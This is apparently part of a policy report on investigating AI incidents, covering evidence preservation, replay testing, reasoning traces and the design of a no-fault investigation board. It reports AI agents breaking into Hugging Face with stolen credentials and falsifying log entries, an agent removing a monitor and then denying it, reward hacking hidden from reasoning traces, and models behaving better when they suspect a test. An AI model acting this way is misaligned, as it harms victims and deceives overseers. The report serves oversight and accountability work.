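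*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the evidence into three groups: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. It also matches each item to the causes that item can reveal. A cause may lie in how the developer built the system, in the task and its surroundings, or in a mistake the agent made, such as overlooking an input.

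| Group | Evidence | How it disappears | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, actions and replies | Routine deletion | What people asked for, what the agent did and what it reported |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces | Routine deletion | Whether the agent had the correct information before it made a false statement |
| Activity logs | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | A later edit overwrites it | Whether the company's own instructions encouraged the behavior |
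| System documentation and access | Exact model version and settings | An update replaces it | Whether the same system does it again |
| Tool information | Tools and permissions | Staff change them after the incident | What the agent could reach, and who allowed it |
| Company records | Monitoring alerts and staff notes | Alerts expire | What the company knew, and when |

The last row comes from outside the three groups. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that investigators also need the organizational context, such as who approved a change and how staff passed on a warning.

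The Hugging Face intrusion shows why. On June 27, almost two weeks before the intrusion began, a security tool alerted OpenAI that agents were scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and saw that agents were using a software server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The leaders of the July response did not know about the board, so an investigator who interviewed only them would wrongly conclude that nobody at the company had known about it.

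However, an empty alert log is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

An agency should send a preservation demand on the day it hears of an incident, even if it hasn't yet decided which law applies, because the records may soon be deleted. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept prompts and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Under a 30-day rule, the records are gone by the time a customer complains six weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic also let some approved customers opt out of storage, in which case the only surviving copy may be on the customer's computers.

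The demand should name each item in the table, along with the model's settings. These include the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, and the random seed, a number that helps reproduce a particular run. The demand should also go to outside companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used a storage account and a rented computer that belonged to neither company, and both held evidence.

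Repairs can destroy evidence too. OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on July 5. On July 20 its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and the company wiped and reinstalled the machines it knew the agents had compromised. A company shouldn't leave intruders running for an investigator's benefit, but it can usually copy a disk before wiping it.

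Whoever makes a copy should record its hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Anyone can recalculate the hash later to check whether the file has changed. The agency can therefore leave a sealed copy of the model's weights with the developer and keep only the hash, which is safer if the agency's own security is weak. Even METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

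### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face reconstructed much of the attack without OpenAI's help. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face retrieved many of the agents' logs from the rented computer the agents had used as a base, then matched them with records from its own servers.

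The security firm HiddenLayer notes in *Hugging Face agent intrusion analysis* that evidence of this kind seldom reaches anyone outside an incident response team. The evidence let Hugging Face establish the order of events, how the agents got in and which customer data they read, and it helped with the timing. Hugging Face later corrected its account of the intrusion's length, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The recovered activity spanned about four and a half days, but the agents were inside the company's systems for only about two and a half.

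Counting the actions in an agent's records does not show how many of them caused harm. *SEC536*, a course page from the security training company SANS, describes the records as polluted with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malicious software. An agent may also write that it has copied a database when the attempt failed. An investigator should confirm each important entry in a second record, preferably one from the system the agent claimed to have changed.

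Hugging Face couldn't identify the developer from its own records until it compared findings with OpenAI on July 20. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files from the outside storage account, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. A regulator could make this comparison itself when a victim and a suspected developer aren't talking to each other.

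### What only OpenAI's records could show

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

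The agents' reasoning traces also showed that many had tasks they believed were impossible, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Hugging Face had earlier inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test. Both motives lead to cheating, but they require different fixes. Removing the impossible tasks might have prevented much of the cheating, whereas hiding the solutions would have done little about the main motive.

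Even OpenAI's records had gaps. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and none included the time of each action. METR also found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so an investigator should check them against records the agents couldn't alter.

How the company selects records matters as much as how complete they are. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Investigators can use such a sample to learn how an attack worked, but not to estimate what share of agents took part. After METR pointed out the sample's limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. A regulator should ask for the search terms along with the results.

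The roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full unaided. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, reading them all at normal speed would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. METR therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading, but the model missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

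GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that this method would fail completely if the models were scheming together. METR noticed no deception by the model but acknowledged that it could not rule it out.

An agency would do better to use a model from a different developer and to choose it before an incident. Hugging Face first tried to analyze an attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. After the model's analysis, people should check a random sample of its conclusions, including those about records it marked as unimportant.

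### Levels of access to the model

Logs record what a model did in one instance. To find out whether it tends to behave that way, investigators have to run it again, and what they can learn depends on their access to the model.

| Access | What investigators can do | What they still can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Act as ordinary users and save the answers | Which version answered, and under what hidden instructions |
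| Developer interface (API) | Repeat a task thousands of times with chosen instructions and tools | How the original system behaved, if its version or safeguards differed |
| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | Run the saved version with its original instructions and read its full reasoning | What happens inside the network |
| Full internal access ("white-box") | Measure and alter the network's internal activity | What in its training caused the behavior, without the training records |

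Investigators can show that a shop's chatbot invents refund policies by testing the public product. Public access is nearly useless for investigating the GPT-6 Astra agent that denied removing a monitoring component, because the agent was working inside OpenAI with internal tools. Investigators would need at least partial internal access. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers set up secure programs for such access in advance, and that a severe enough incident could justify using them.

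Internal measurements can provide leads when a model's reasoning doesn't reveal deception. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, or cheating on a task to earn a high score. A regulator could use a detector based on such a signal to choose which of a million logs its staff should read, then rely on the logs themselves as evidence.

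METR had no access to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model whose agents had just broken into another company, but it prevented METR from changing one condition, such as whether the task was possible, to see whether the agents still cheated. METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For a model this dangerous, a regulator could require the developer to run the tests on an isolated computer while the regulator's experts watch.

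### How many runs are enough

Suppose a model misreports its work in a fraction *p* of its tasks. The chance that it does so in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more cases, investigators need (1 − *p*)^*n* to be at most 5%, which takes *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) runs, rounded up.

| True rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Expected cases in 10 million conversations |
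|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

A company that finds no problem in 300 runs can fairly claim that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that the problem doesn't exist. If the true rate is 0.01%, those 300 runs had only a 3% chance of revealing it, yet about 1,000 conversations in 10 million would contain a false report.

Seeing one lie doesn't establish how often the model lies. If it lies in 30 of 500 runs, the best estimate is 6%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 8%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem, but not to show that a new version that lies in 5% of test runs is an improvement.

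These figures hold only if the runs are independent. A model with fixed settings may give the same answer every time, so repeating one conversation 299 times might amount to a single test. Investigators should vary irrelevant details, such as file names, and keep the runs from affecting one another.

The figures also assume that investigators recognize every false report. If their checking program catches only 80% of them, they need 373 runs instead of 299 to detect a problem that occurs in 1% of runs. False alarms matter more when the behavior is rare. With a true rate of 0.01%, a program that wrongly flags one honest report in a thousand would produce about ten false alarms for every real case. People therefore have to review the flagged conversations before anyone reports a total.

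A random sample of real conversations is usually better than a new test for detecting rare behavior, because the company has already run the model millions of times in actual use. New runs are more useful for finding out why the model misbehaved, since investigators can change the conditions.

### Why a test may not match real use

A model may behave differently when it has reason to think someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When the prompt also stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

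The post calls its results tentative, and they come from a single task. But a gap that large could change the outcome of an investigation. An investigator would need only eight runs to be 95% sure of seeing behavior that occurs 34% of the time, but 42 if it occurs 7% of the time. Someone who stopped after 20 runs without seeing the behavior could wrongly clear the model. The replay should use the original instructions and realistic files, with nothing in them that identifies it as a test.

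Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is in use. OpenAI points out that the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic reviews of its commercial products. The intrusion therefore leaves open whether ChatGPT customers face the same risk. A regulator could find out by running a harmless version of the task with the commercial safeguards on.

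The influence of other agents is harder to reproduce. Many of the agents at OpenAI joined the attack after reading messages from others, so an agent tested alone in a clean environment might never have attempted it. Websites and software also change between an incident and a replay. Ezell and colleagues recommend saving what each tool returned to the agent. Investigators could then give the model those results instead of letting it search the live internet.

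### What reasoning traces can prove

A reasoning trace is strong evidence when it contains an admission. In 2025 OpenAI tested automated monitors on a form of cheating in which an agent made failing software appear to pass its tests. A monitor given only the agent's actions detected 60% of cases, while one also given the agent's reasoning detected 95%, according to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026).

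A trace without an admission is much weaker evidence of innocence. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) examines whether traces reflect how a model reached its answer. The researchers slipped hints into questions and looked for cases where Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match. Naru News reports that the model's reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four.

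Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.

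Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 and omitted 11. By the end, it would have taken 126, mentioning 80 and omitting 46. An investigator who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a slight improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and omitting more of them.

This was a small run that did not produce any released model, so the percentages don't apply to Gemini as customers use it. In a similar Google run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty most likely caused the drop in mentions.

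Training choices other than penalizing a model's reasoning may also make that reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that learned to cheat during training. When the researchers added a common setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its original behavior, the model still cheated, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

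Investigators should therefore compare the model's reasoning traces with its actions before relying on the traces. They should also ask the developer whether any part of training rewarded or penalized the content of the traces. If the developer can't answer, investigators have a reason to trust the traces less.

### Error, instruction-following or deception

The reason a model made a false statement seldom matters in consumer law, but it can determine whether the model used "deceptive techniques" under California's SB 53. In research on models that sabotage their work, Anthropic considers what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning and how its behavior changed in similar runs.

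The removal and the false denial in the Astra incident may have different causes. By OpenAI's account, the removal looks like instruction-following, even if the agent misread the instruction, but that account doesn't explain the denial.

One innocent explanation is that the agent lost track of its change during a long task. Investigators should check whether a record of the removal was still in the text available to the model when it answered. They can then rerun the task and give the agent, but not the programmer, an accurate list of the changes. If the false denials stop, they were probably caused by error.

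The agent might also have been following an instruction about its report, such as one to confirm that every checklist item was complete. Investigators can look for an instruction like this and rerun the task without it.

Deception in the narrower sense is more likely if the model's reasoning mentions the removal just before the model denies it, or if the denials depend on whether the programmer can check. To test for the latter, investigators could tell the agent in some runs that the programmer will review every change, without giving the agent a list. They should change one condition at a time, because an agent with both the list and the warning might become honest for either reason.

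*Why do models task game* applies this approach to models that satisfy a task's scoring without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended on what it believed about oversight, how capable the grader was and whether partial success would earn points. A crude habit would be less sensitive to those conditions. The research also found that following instructions did not fully explain the behavior in three models, including DeepSeek's.

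Such results show what a model's behavior depends on, but they don't prove intent. An investigator's report should state how often the behavior occurred under each condition and which explanations the tests made less likely. If the saved version is gone and the trace doesn't explain the false statement, the investigator may be able to conclude only that the agent made it for unknown reasons. That finding would still be enough for many consumer cases.

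### Who can do the work

Few public bodies employ many people who could run these tests and defend them in court. The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024, mostly lawyers and economists, and created its Office of Technology only in 2023. For the 2026 fiscal year, it asked Congress for about $384 million to fund roughly 1,100 staff across every industry it regulates. The EU AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but its evaluation unit had just 36 in the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute is better resourced, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025.

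Nonprofits can now compete with these bodies for staff. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months for work that includes investigating incidents.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI took three investigators' time and about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The credits equal about 0.1% of the budget the FTC requested, so the agency could afford a few such investigations a year but not one for every complaint. A public body should pay for the computing or, where the law allows, order the company it is investigating to supply it, but shouldn't accept it as a gift.

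The rarer the behavior, the more it costs to detect by replay. If one run of a long coding task costs $20, the 299 runs needed to detect a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs would cost about $6,000. Detecting one that occurs in 0.01% of runs would cost about $600,000.

An agency can hire experts, contract for them or borrow them:

- **Hiring** gives an agency people who know its cases and can act on the first day. Pay is the main obstacle, since the general US federal pay scale stops at around $200,000 a year and leading AI companies offer experienced researchers several times that.
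- **Contracting** suits large, well-defined jobs such as running 30,000 tests. In 2025 the AI Office sought contractors for about €9 million of technical work on systemic risks, including loss of control. The best firms may also work for developers, so an agency should make them disclose those clients and bar them from cases involving a recent one.
- **Borrowing** can bring in rare skills, such as reading a network's internal activity. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for two years, with a possible extension to four. But borrowed experts eventually leave, and some may hope to work for the company they are investigating.

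Most agencies would do best with a small permanent team that writes the preservation demands, designs the tests and checks other people's results. Contractors would run the large tests, and borrowed specialists would examine the model's internals. If an agency can afford only one or two engineers, they should start with the preservation demands, because the agency can pay for more tests later but can't recover deleted logs.

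## Designing an incident investigation body

Most bodies that can force an AI company to produce evidence are looking for violations of the law, but most outside experts who can explain why a model misbehaved need the company's permission to investigate. The United States uses a different kind of body for plane crashes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, can demand evidence from an airline or manufacturer but can't fine or sue them. Its investigations are no-fault, meaning it looks for the causes of an accident and recommends changes without deciding who is legally liable.

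A similar board for AI would suit incidents like the GPT-6 Astra agent's false denial that it had removed a monitoring component. The lie may not have broken any law, but other companies run similar agents and would benefit from knowing why it happened.

### How the transportation board works

The NTSB investigates accidents in industries that other agencies regulate, and it sometimes has to criticize those agencies. Congress created it in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, then cut those ties in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, the board urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2019 to reconsider assumptions about pilots' reactions that the FAA had accepted when it certified the plane. FAA staff would have found it harder to question assumptions their own agency had accepted.

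The need for independence applies to AI with little change. An AI board would need to be separate from any AI regulator and from CAISI, the federal office that tests models. If CAISI had tested a model before release and missed a problem, its staff could hardly judge that failure impartially.

The NTSB can also subpoena witnesses and records, enter accident sites and remove wreckage. An AI board would need subpoenas even more, because it would have no wreckage to collect. Everything that could explain the Astra agent's lie is on OpenAI's computers.

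When the NTSB investigated a fatal 2016 crash in Florida involving Tesla's Autopilot, it had to rely on Tesla to convert the car's data into a readable form with the company's own software. An AI investigation board should therefore be able to demand logs and models, along with the tools needed to read the logs and rerun the models.

A subpoena can't recover records a company has deleted. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight. Investigators wanted factory video from September 2023, when workers had opened and closed the panel, but Boeing kept its recordings for only 30 days. Planes carry flight recorders because regulators require them. AI agents need an equivalent rule, especially since a developer may replace a model within weeks. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require developers to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce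 bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

The no-fault rule encourages people to talk. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that pressing for the names of frontline workers could discourage Boeing employees from giving information. OpenAI's engineers might be similarly reluctant to explain to a prosecutor why they let a hacking test continue.

The no-fault rule also suits incidents with no obvious culprit. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that caused OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. An enforcement agency would probably look for a manager who had ignored a warning. A no-fault investigator can conclude that several reasonable decisions interacted badly, and can recommend testing changes together.

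Aviation investigators often sort causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, supervision, and the organization. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the unsafe act was using stolen credentials. The conditions included tasks the agents believed were impossible. Supervisors let the test continue after an alert, and the organization failed to tell the people leading the response about the agents' message board. An investigator who considered only the unsafe act would recommend changing the model's behavior and leave the other causes unaddressed.

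The NTSB's party system is harder to copy. With only about 400 staff, the board invites organizations involved in an accident to supply technical experts. These parties help collect facts and can propose findings, but they don't write the analysis, and they can't send lawyers or insurers to represent them. The board can also remove a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of another fatal crash after the company released information about it.

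After a plane crash, the manufacturer, the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA have different interests, so each has a reason to challenge the others' accounts. When a model deceives its own developer, the developer may be the only party. An AI investigation board could invite the victim of a break-in, the cloud provider and an outside evaluator such as METR. It should be more careful about inviting engineers from a rival developer, who would understand the evidence best but could learn valuable secrets.

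Federal law also bars people from using the NTSB's reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can use factual material that its investigators collected. Companies can therefore help the board without having its conclusions used against them in those lawsuits. For AI incidents, this protection could hurt victims more, because they often have little evidence of their own. Congress should limit the protection to the board's analysis and conclusions, and keep logs and emails available to plaintiffs through discovery.

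The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. It says recipients have adopted more than 80% of them, partly because the Department of Transportation must answer within 90 days and can turn a recommendation into a rule. Private companies don't have to answer. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. By February 2020 Tesla hadn't formally replied.

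This weakness would be worse for an AI board, because the United States has no AI regulator comparable to the FAA. Congress should at least require developers to respond publicly to each recommendation within a fixed time. A developer that rejected a recommendation would then have to give reasons that its customers and a court could read.

### What went wrong with the cyber board

The federal government has tried this model for software. President Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order called for a review board modeled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Cyber Safety Review Board the following year. Its members came from government and industry and kept their regular jobs, and the board had no subpoena power.

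The Cyber Safety Review Board still produced one impressive investigation. In 2023 Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of senior US officials. The board's April 2024 report called the intrusion preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture. It also found that Microsoft had published a mistaken explanation of how the hackers got in. Microsoft admitted the mistake to the board in November 2023 but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

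A board without subpoena power can expose a misleading statement if the company cooperates. Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, since the US government is one of its largest customers. A company with less to lose could have refused to answer the board's questions without penalty.

The board had weak powers and even weaker legal protection. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed all of its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. No statute protected the members or required anyone to finish the investigation.

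DHS had tried to fix part of this in *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), a draft that would have established the board in law. It would have required members from industry to give their own expert opinions rather than represent their employers, and would have subjected them to several federal criminal laws, including those on conflicts of interest and leaking trade secrets. Congress did not pass it. *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, examined the board's "expectations, outcomes, and enduring questions".

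A statute only partly protects a board's independence. By law, a president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet President Trump removed Alvin Brown in May 2025. The Supreme Court has also weakened such limits since 2020. An AI board should therefore have permanent staff who can continue an investigation and publish its factual record even when the board has no members.

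### What Congress is considering

Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 bill is the closest to the NTSB model. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts on its staff. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the board would work separately from regulators and would not assign legal fault or liability. Markey argues that the public is learning about AI-driven hacks "piecemeal" from companies that have little incentive to disclose their failures.

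Most of the other bills would create a regulator or a reporting duty. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the revised FRONTIER Act, a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could arrange evaluations of advanced models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

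U.S. Representative Nathaniel Moran's proposed *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) focuses on notification. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, proposed in July, would create an AI Risk Board to write tests and best practices, not to investigate incidents.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Main powers | Who would run it | Status in early December 2026 |
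|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's investigations board | Hacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses | Subpoena witnesses, review causes | Five Senate-confirmed members, at most three from one party | Introduced in September |
| Warner's AI Risk Board | Voluntary incident reports to NIST | Set tests and best practices | Officials and outside experts, within NIST | Proposed in July |
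| AI Incident Reporting Act | Loss of human control, theft of model weights | Require reports | Commerce Department | Proposed in June |
| FRONTIER Act | A critical safety incident, including some deception of developers | Receive reports, license private assessors, block models | Commerce Department | Revised in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Evaluation of an advanced model | Block models | Commerce Department | Discussion draft |
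| MONITOR Act | Planned release of an advanced model | Grant or refuse a license | Commerce Department | Introduced in December |
| Australia's AI safety regulator | Incidents and possibly "misaligned behaviour" | Penalize refusal of independent checks or late reporting | A new national regulator | Legislation due in 2027 |

Markey's bill has the right structure but too narrow a scope. It would not cover the Astra agent's lie, because the agent didn't hack anyone. It would probably not cover the Medicare breach either, because that affected a foreign government. The Hugging Face intrusion would qualify only if the company counted as critical infrastructure. The bill would also have the board coordinate with the secretary of commerce, which could be awkward if Congress put the new AI regulator in the same department.

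A bipartisan group has proposed a new cyber and AI review board amid a series of tech outages (DiMolfetta, November 18, 2026). The government said it had no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages, which is a fair argument for a board that can start work before anyone knows the cause. Congress should check that the new board has subpoena power and legal protection for its members, both of which its predecessor lacked. Warner also proposed a separate AI Safety Board, which opponents blocked on September 29.

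The FRONTIER Act is the most explicit about deception. Its July version already made some lies to developers reportable, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But the definition closely follows California's, so the Astra incident would probably not qualify either.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) relies on licensed private organizations to assess the largest developers' safety frameworks. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the July bill did little more than define the new under secretary's post, while an earlier draft authorized $100 million a year and higher pay for technical experts. An office without money or engineers could receive reports of deception but would struggle to investigate them.

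Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have their own bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In September they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

These regulators would complement an investigation board by turning its recommendations into rules. But a regulator that approved a model should not also lead the inquiry into why the model deceived people. This conflict of interest would be particularly likely under the MONITOR Act, because the regulator would have approved every licensed model.

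*Foundations for the Future* (Stix, 2021) proposed four possible roles for a European AI agency: coordinator, analyser, developer and investigator. Stix warned that institutions are hard to change once governments have established them. The EU made its AI Office responsible for both enforcement and technical evaluation, so an investigator there might have to examine a colleague's earlier decision. Australia's planned regulator could have the same problem.

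A country could extend an existing safety board to AI instead of creating a new one, though it would have to hire people who can test models. The Dutch Safety Board, for example, investigates accidents in many sectors without assigning blame, and in 2021 it published a report on security flaws in software made by Citrix, an American company.

### Which incidents to investigate

The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, but it chooses which highway crashes to examine. An AI board should likewise choose most of its cases, because its staff couldn't investigate every chatbot that invents a refund policy. A consumer agency can usually handle that kind of case.

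Congress should still make some inquiries mandatory, so that the board can't ignore an incident that embarrasses the government or a powerful company. Good candidates are cases where an AI agent breaks into a system without being told to attack, or where a deployed model disables its monitoring and then lies about it. When deciding whether to investigate other incidents, the board should consider how much others could learn from them, as well as how much damage occurred. Counting losses is a poor way to assess deception because many victims don't know they were misled.

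The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover behavior that undermines people's ability to control a model reliably, with an exception for some evaluations. The exception applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the behavior and was the sole reason for it, the model was not in production use, and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act in deployment. This rule is useful because a developer couldn't exempt behavior just by saying it occurred in a test. The developer would have to consider whether customers might see the same behavior, which an investigator also wants to know.

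That bill also covers some near misses. Developers would have to report an attempted theft of model weights if they judged that it had a credible prospect of success. Warner's bill covers more, since it defines a safety incident as an event that materially increases the risk of harm, but reporting under it would be voluntary.

An incident investigation body should treat near misses as incidents, because a fault that causes a harmless lie can later cause a harmful one. Sidhu and colleagues found that established high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for this.

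Aviation's confidential reporting system is also worth copying. NASA has run it since 1976 for pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The system works partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. An AI board could offer the same protection to engineers, including those who may not qualify as whistleblowers under California's SB 53, such as the programmer whom the Astra agent misled.

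An investigation board could receive more reports than it can fully investigate. Anthropic's scan for hacking incidents alone flagged millions of transcripts. The board should collect near misses in summary form, look for patterns and open only a few full inquiries.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a fault that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. It makes sense for an investigator to open one inquiry for each suspected cause. If several organizations report the same false claims from agents built on one model, the board should examine the model once and list those organizations in its report. It could investigate a case separately if it turned out to have a local cause.

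### Protecting trade secrets

An AI developer has legitimate secrets, including its model's weights and training methods, but it also has a strong incentive to describe embarrassing facts as secrets. When the developer does the redacting, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment, outsiders can't easily tell which kind of information was removed.

The NTSB's board can decide to publish a company's trade secret to protect health and safety, but it must first tell the company and let it comment. For AI, Congress should also let the investigation body publish trade secrets to protect against serious financial harm and break-ins, since deception often causes those rather than injuries.

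The NTSB's rule on cockpit voice recordings would be a useful model for handling reasoning traces. The board can't release the audio, but it publishes the parts of the transcript relevant to the accident. An AI board could likewise publish the passage in which an agent mentions removing a monitor just before denying that it did so, and withhold the surrounding code and users' private data.

The board would rarely need to publish weights, and its staff could run the saved model on the developer's premises. Warner's bill would let his Risk Board close its meetings when members discuss proprietary information. Closed meetings are reasonable, but an investigation board should have to publish what it finds about an incident's cause so that other developers can use it.

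The board may have to delay publishing details of an unrepaired security flaw. It could publish its general finding immediately and set a date for releasing the rest, with an explanation if it misses that date.

### When prosecutors are investigating too

The NTSB's investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies. If the attorney general decides, after consulting the board's chair, that someone may have caused the accident deliberately, the FBI takes the lead and the board assists.

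This rule would work for AI if Congress made clear that "deliberately" refers to people. If a criminal told an agent to steal customers' passwords, the FBI should lead. If an agent broke into a company while looking for the answers to a test, the board should lead, whatever the agent wrote in its reasoning. While the board studied the incident's technical causes, prosecutors could still investigate an executive who lied about it.

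A no-fault inquiry doesn't give witnesses immunity. The ban on using NTSB reports applies to lawsuits for damages, not to prosecutions, so if a prosecutor opened a case first, an AI board's most important witness could invoke the right to silence and refuse to answer its questions.

Congress could offer such witnesses immunity, but that might ruin a later prosecution. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The board should therefore offer immunity only with the Justice Department's agreement.

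A narrower protection would cover most employees. The law could bar prosecutors from using an engineer's statements to the board against that engineer, unless the engineer lied. It could also bar the company from punishing anyone for cooperating. The company should get no equivalent protection. If OpenAI gave its logs to the board, the FTC and California should still be able to demand the same logs from OpenAI.

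The board should have different rules for sharing interviews and records. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the government share incident reports with law enforcement and intelligence agencies, according to a press release published by Capitol Releases. Sharing makes sense when a company reports that an agent has broken into a power plant. But engineers would soon stop talking to a no-fault board that passed their interviews to the police.

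### The case against a new board

Some members of Congress doubt that the country needs more laws. At a House hearing on December 2, Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing ones (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). White also reports that members suggested existing legislation might be enough (*US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

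Existing agencies can pursue many kinds of deception without a new board, as the FTC does with false advertising. But several authorities have asked OpenAI overlapping questions about the Hugging Face intrusion, and none of them has a duty to publish a full account of its causes. A board could reduce this duplication if other agencies relied on its factual record instead of reconstructing the same events.

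Politicization is a more serious worry. A president could fill the board with allies, or a majority could choose to investigate only companies it disliked. House Democrats have signaled that they want to investigate AI firms, and a company might reasonably fear that the fight would extend to the board. Limiting how many members can come from one party would help somewhat. Mandatory inquiries would help more, because the board would have less freedom to pick its targets. Neither would stop a president who was willing to dismiss members, as happened with the cyber board.

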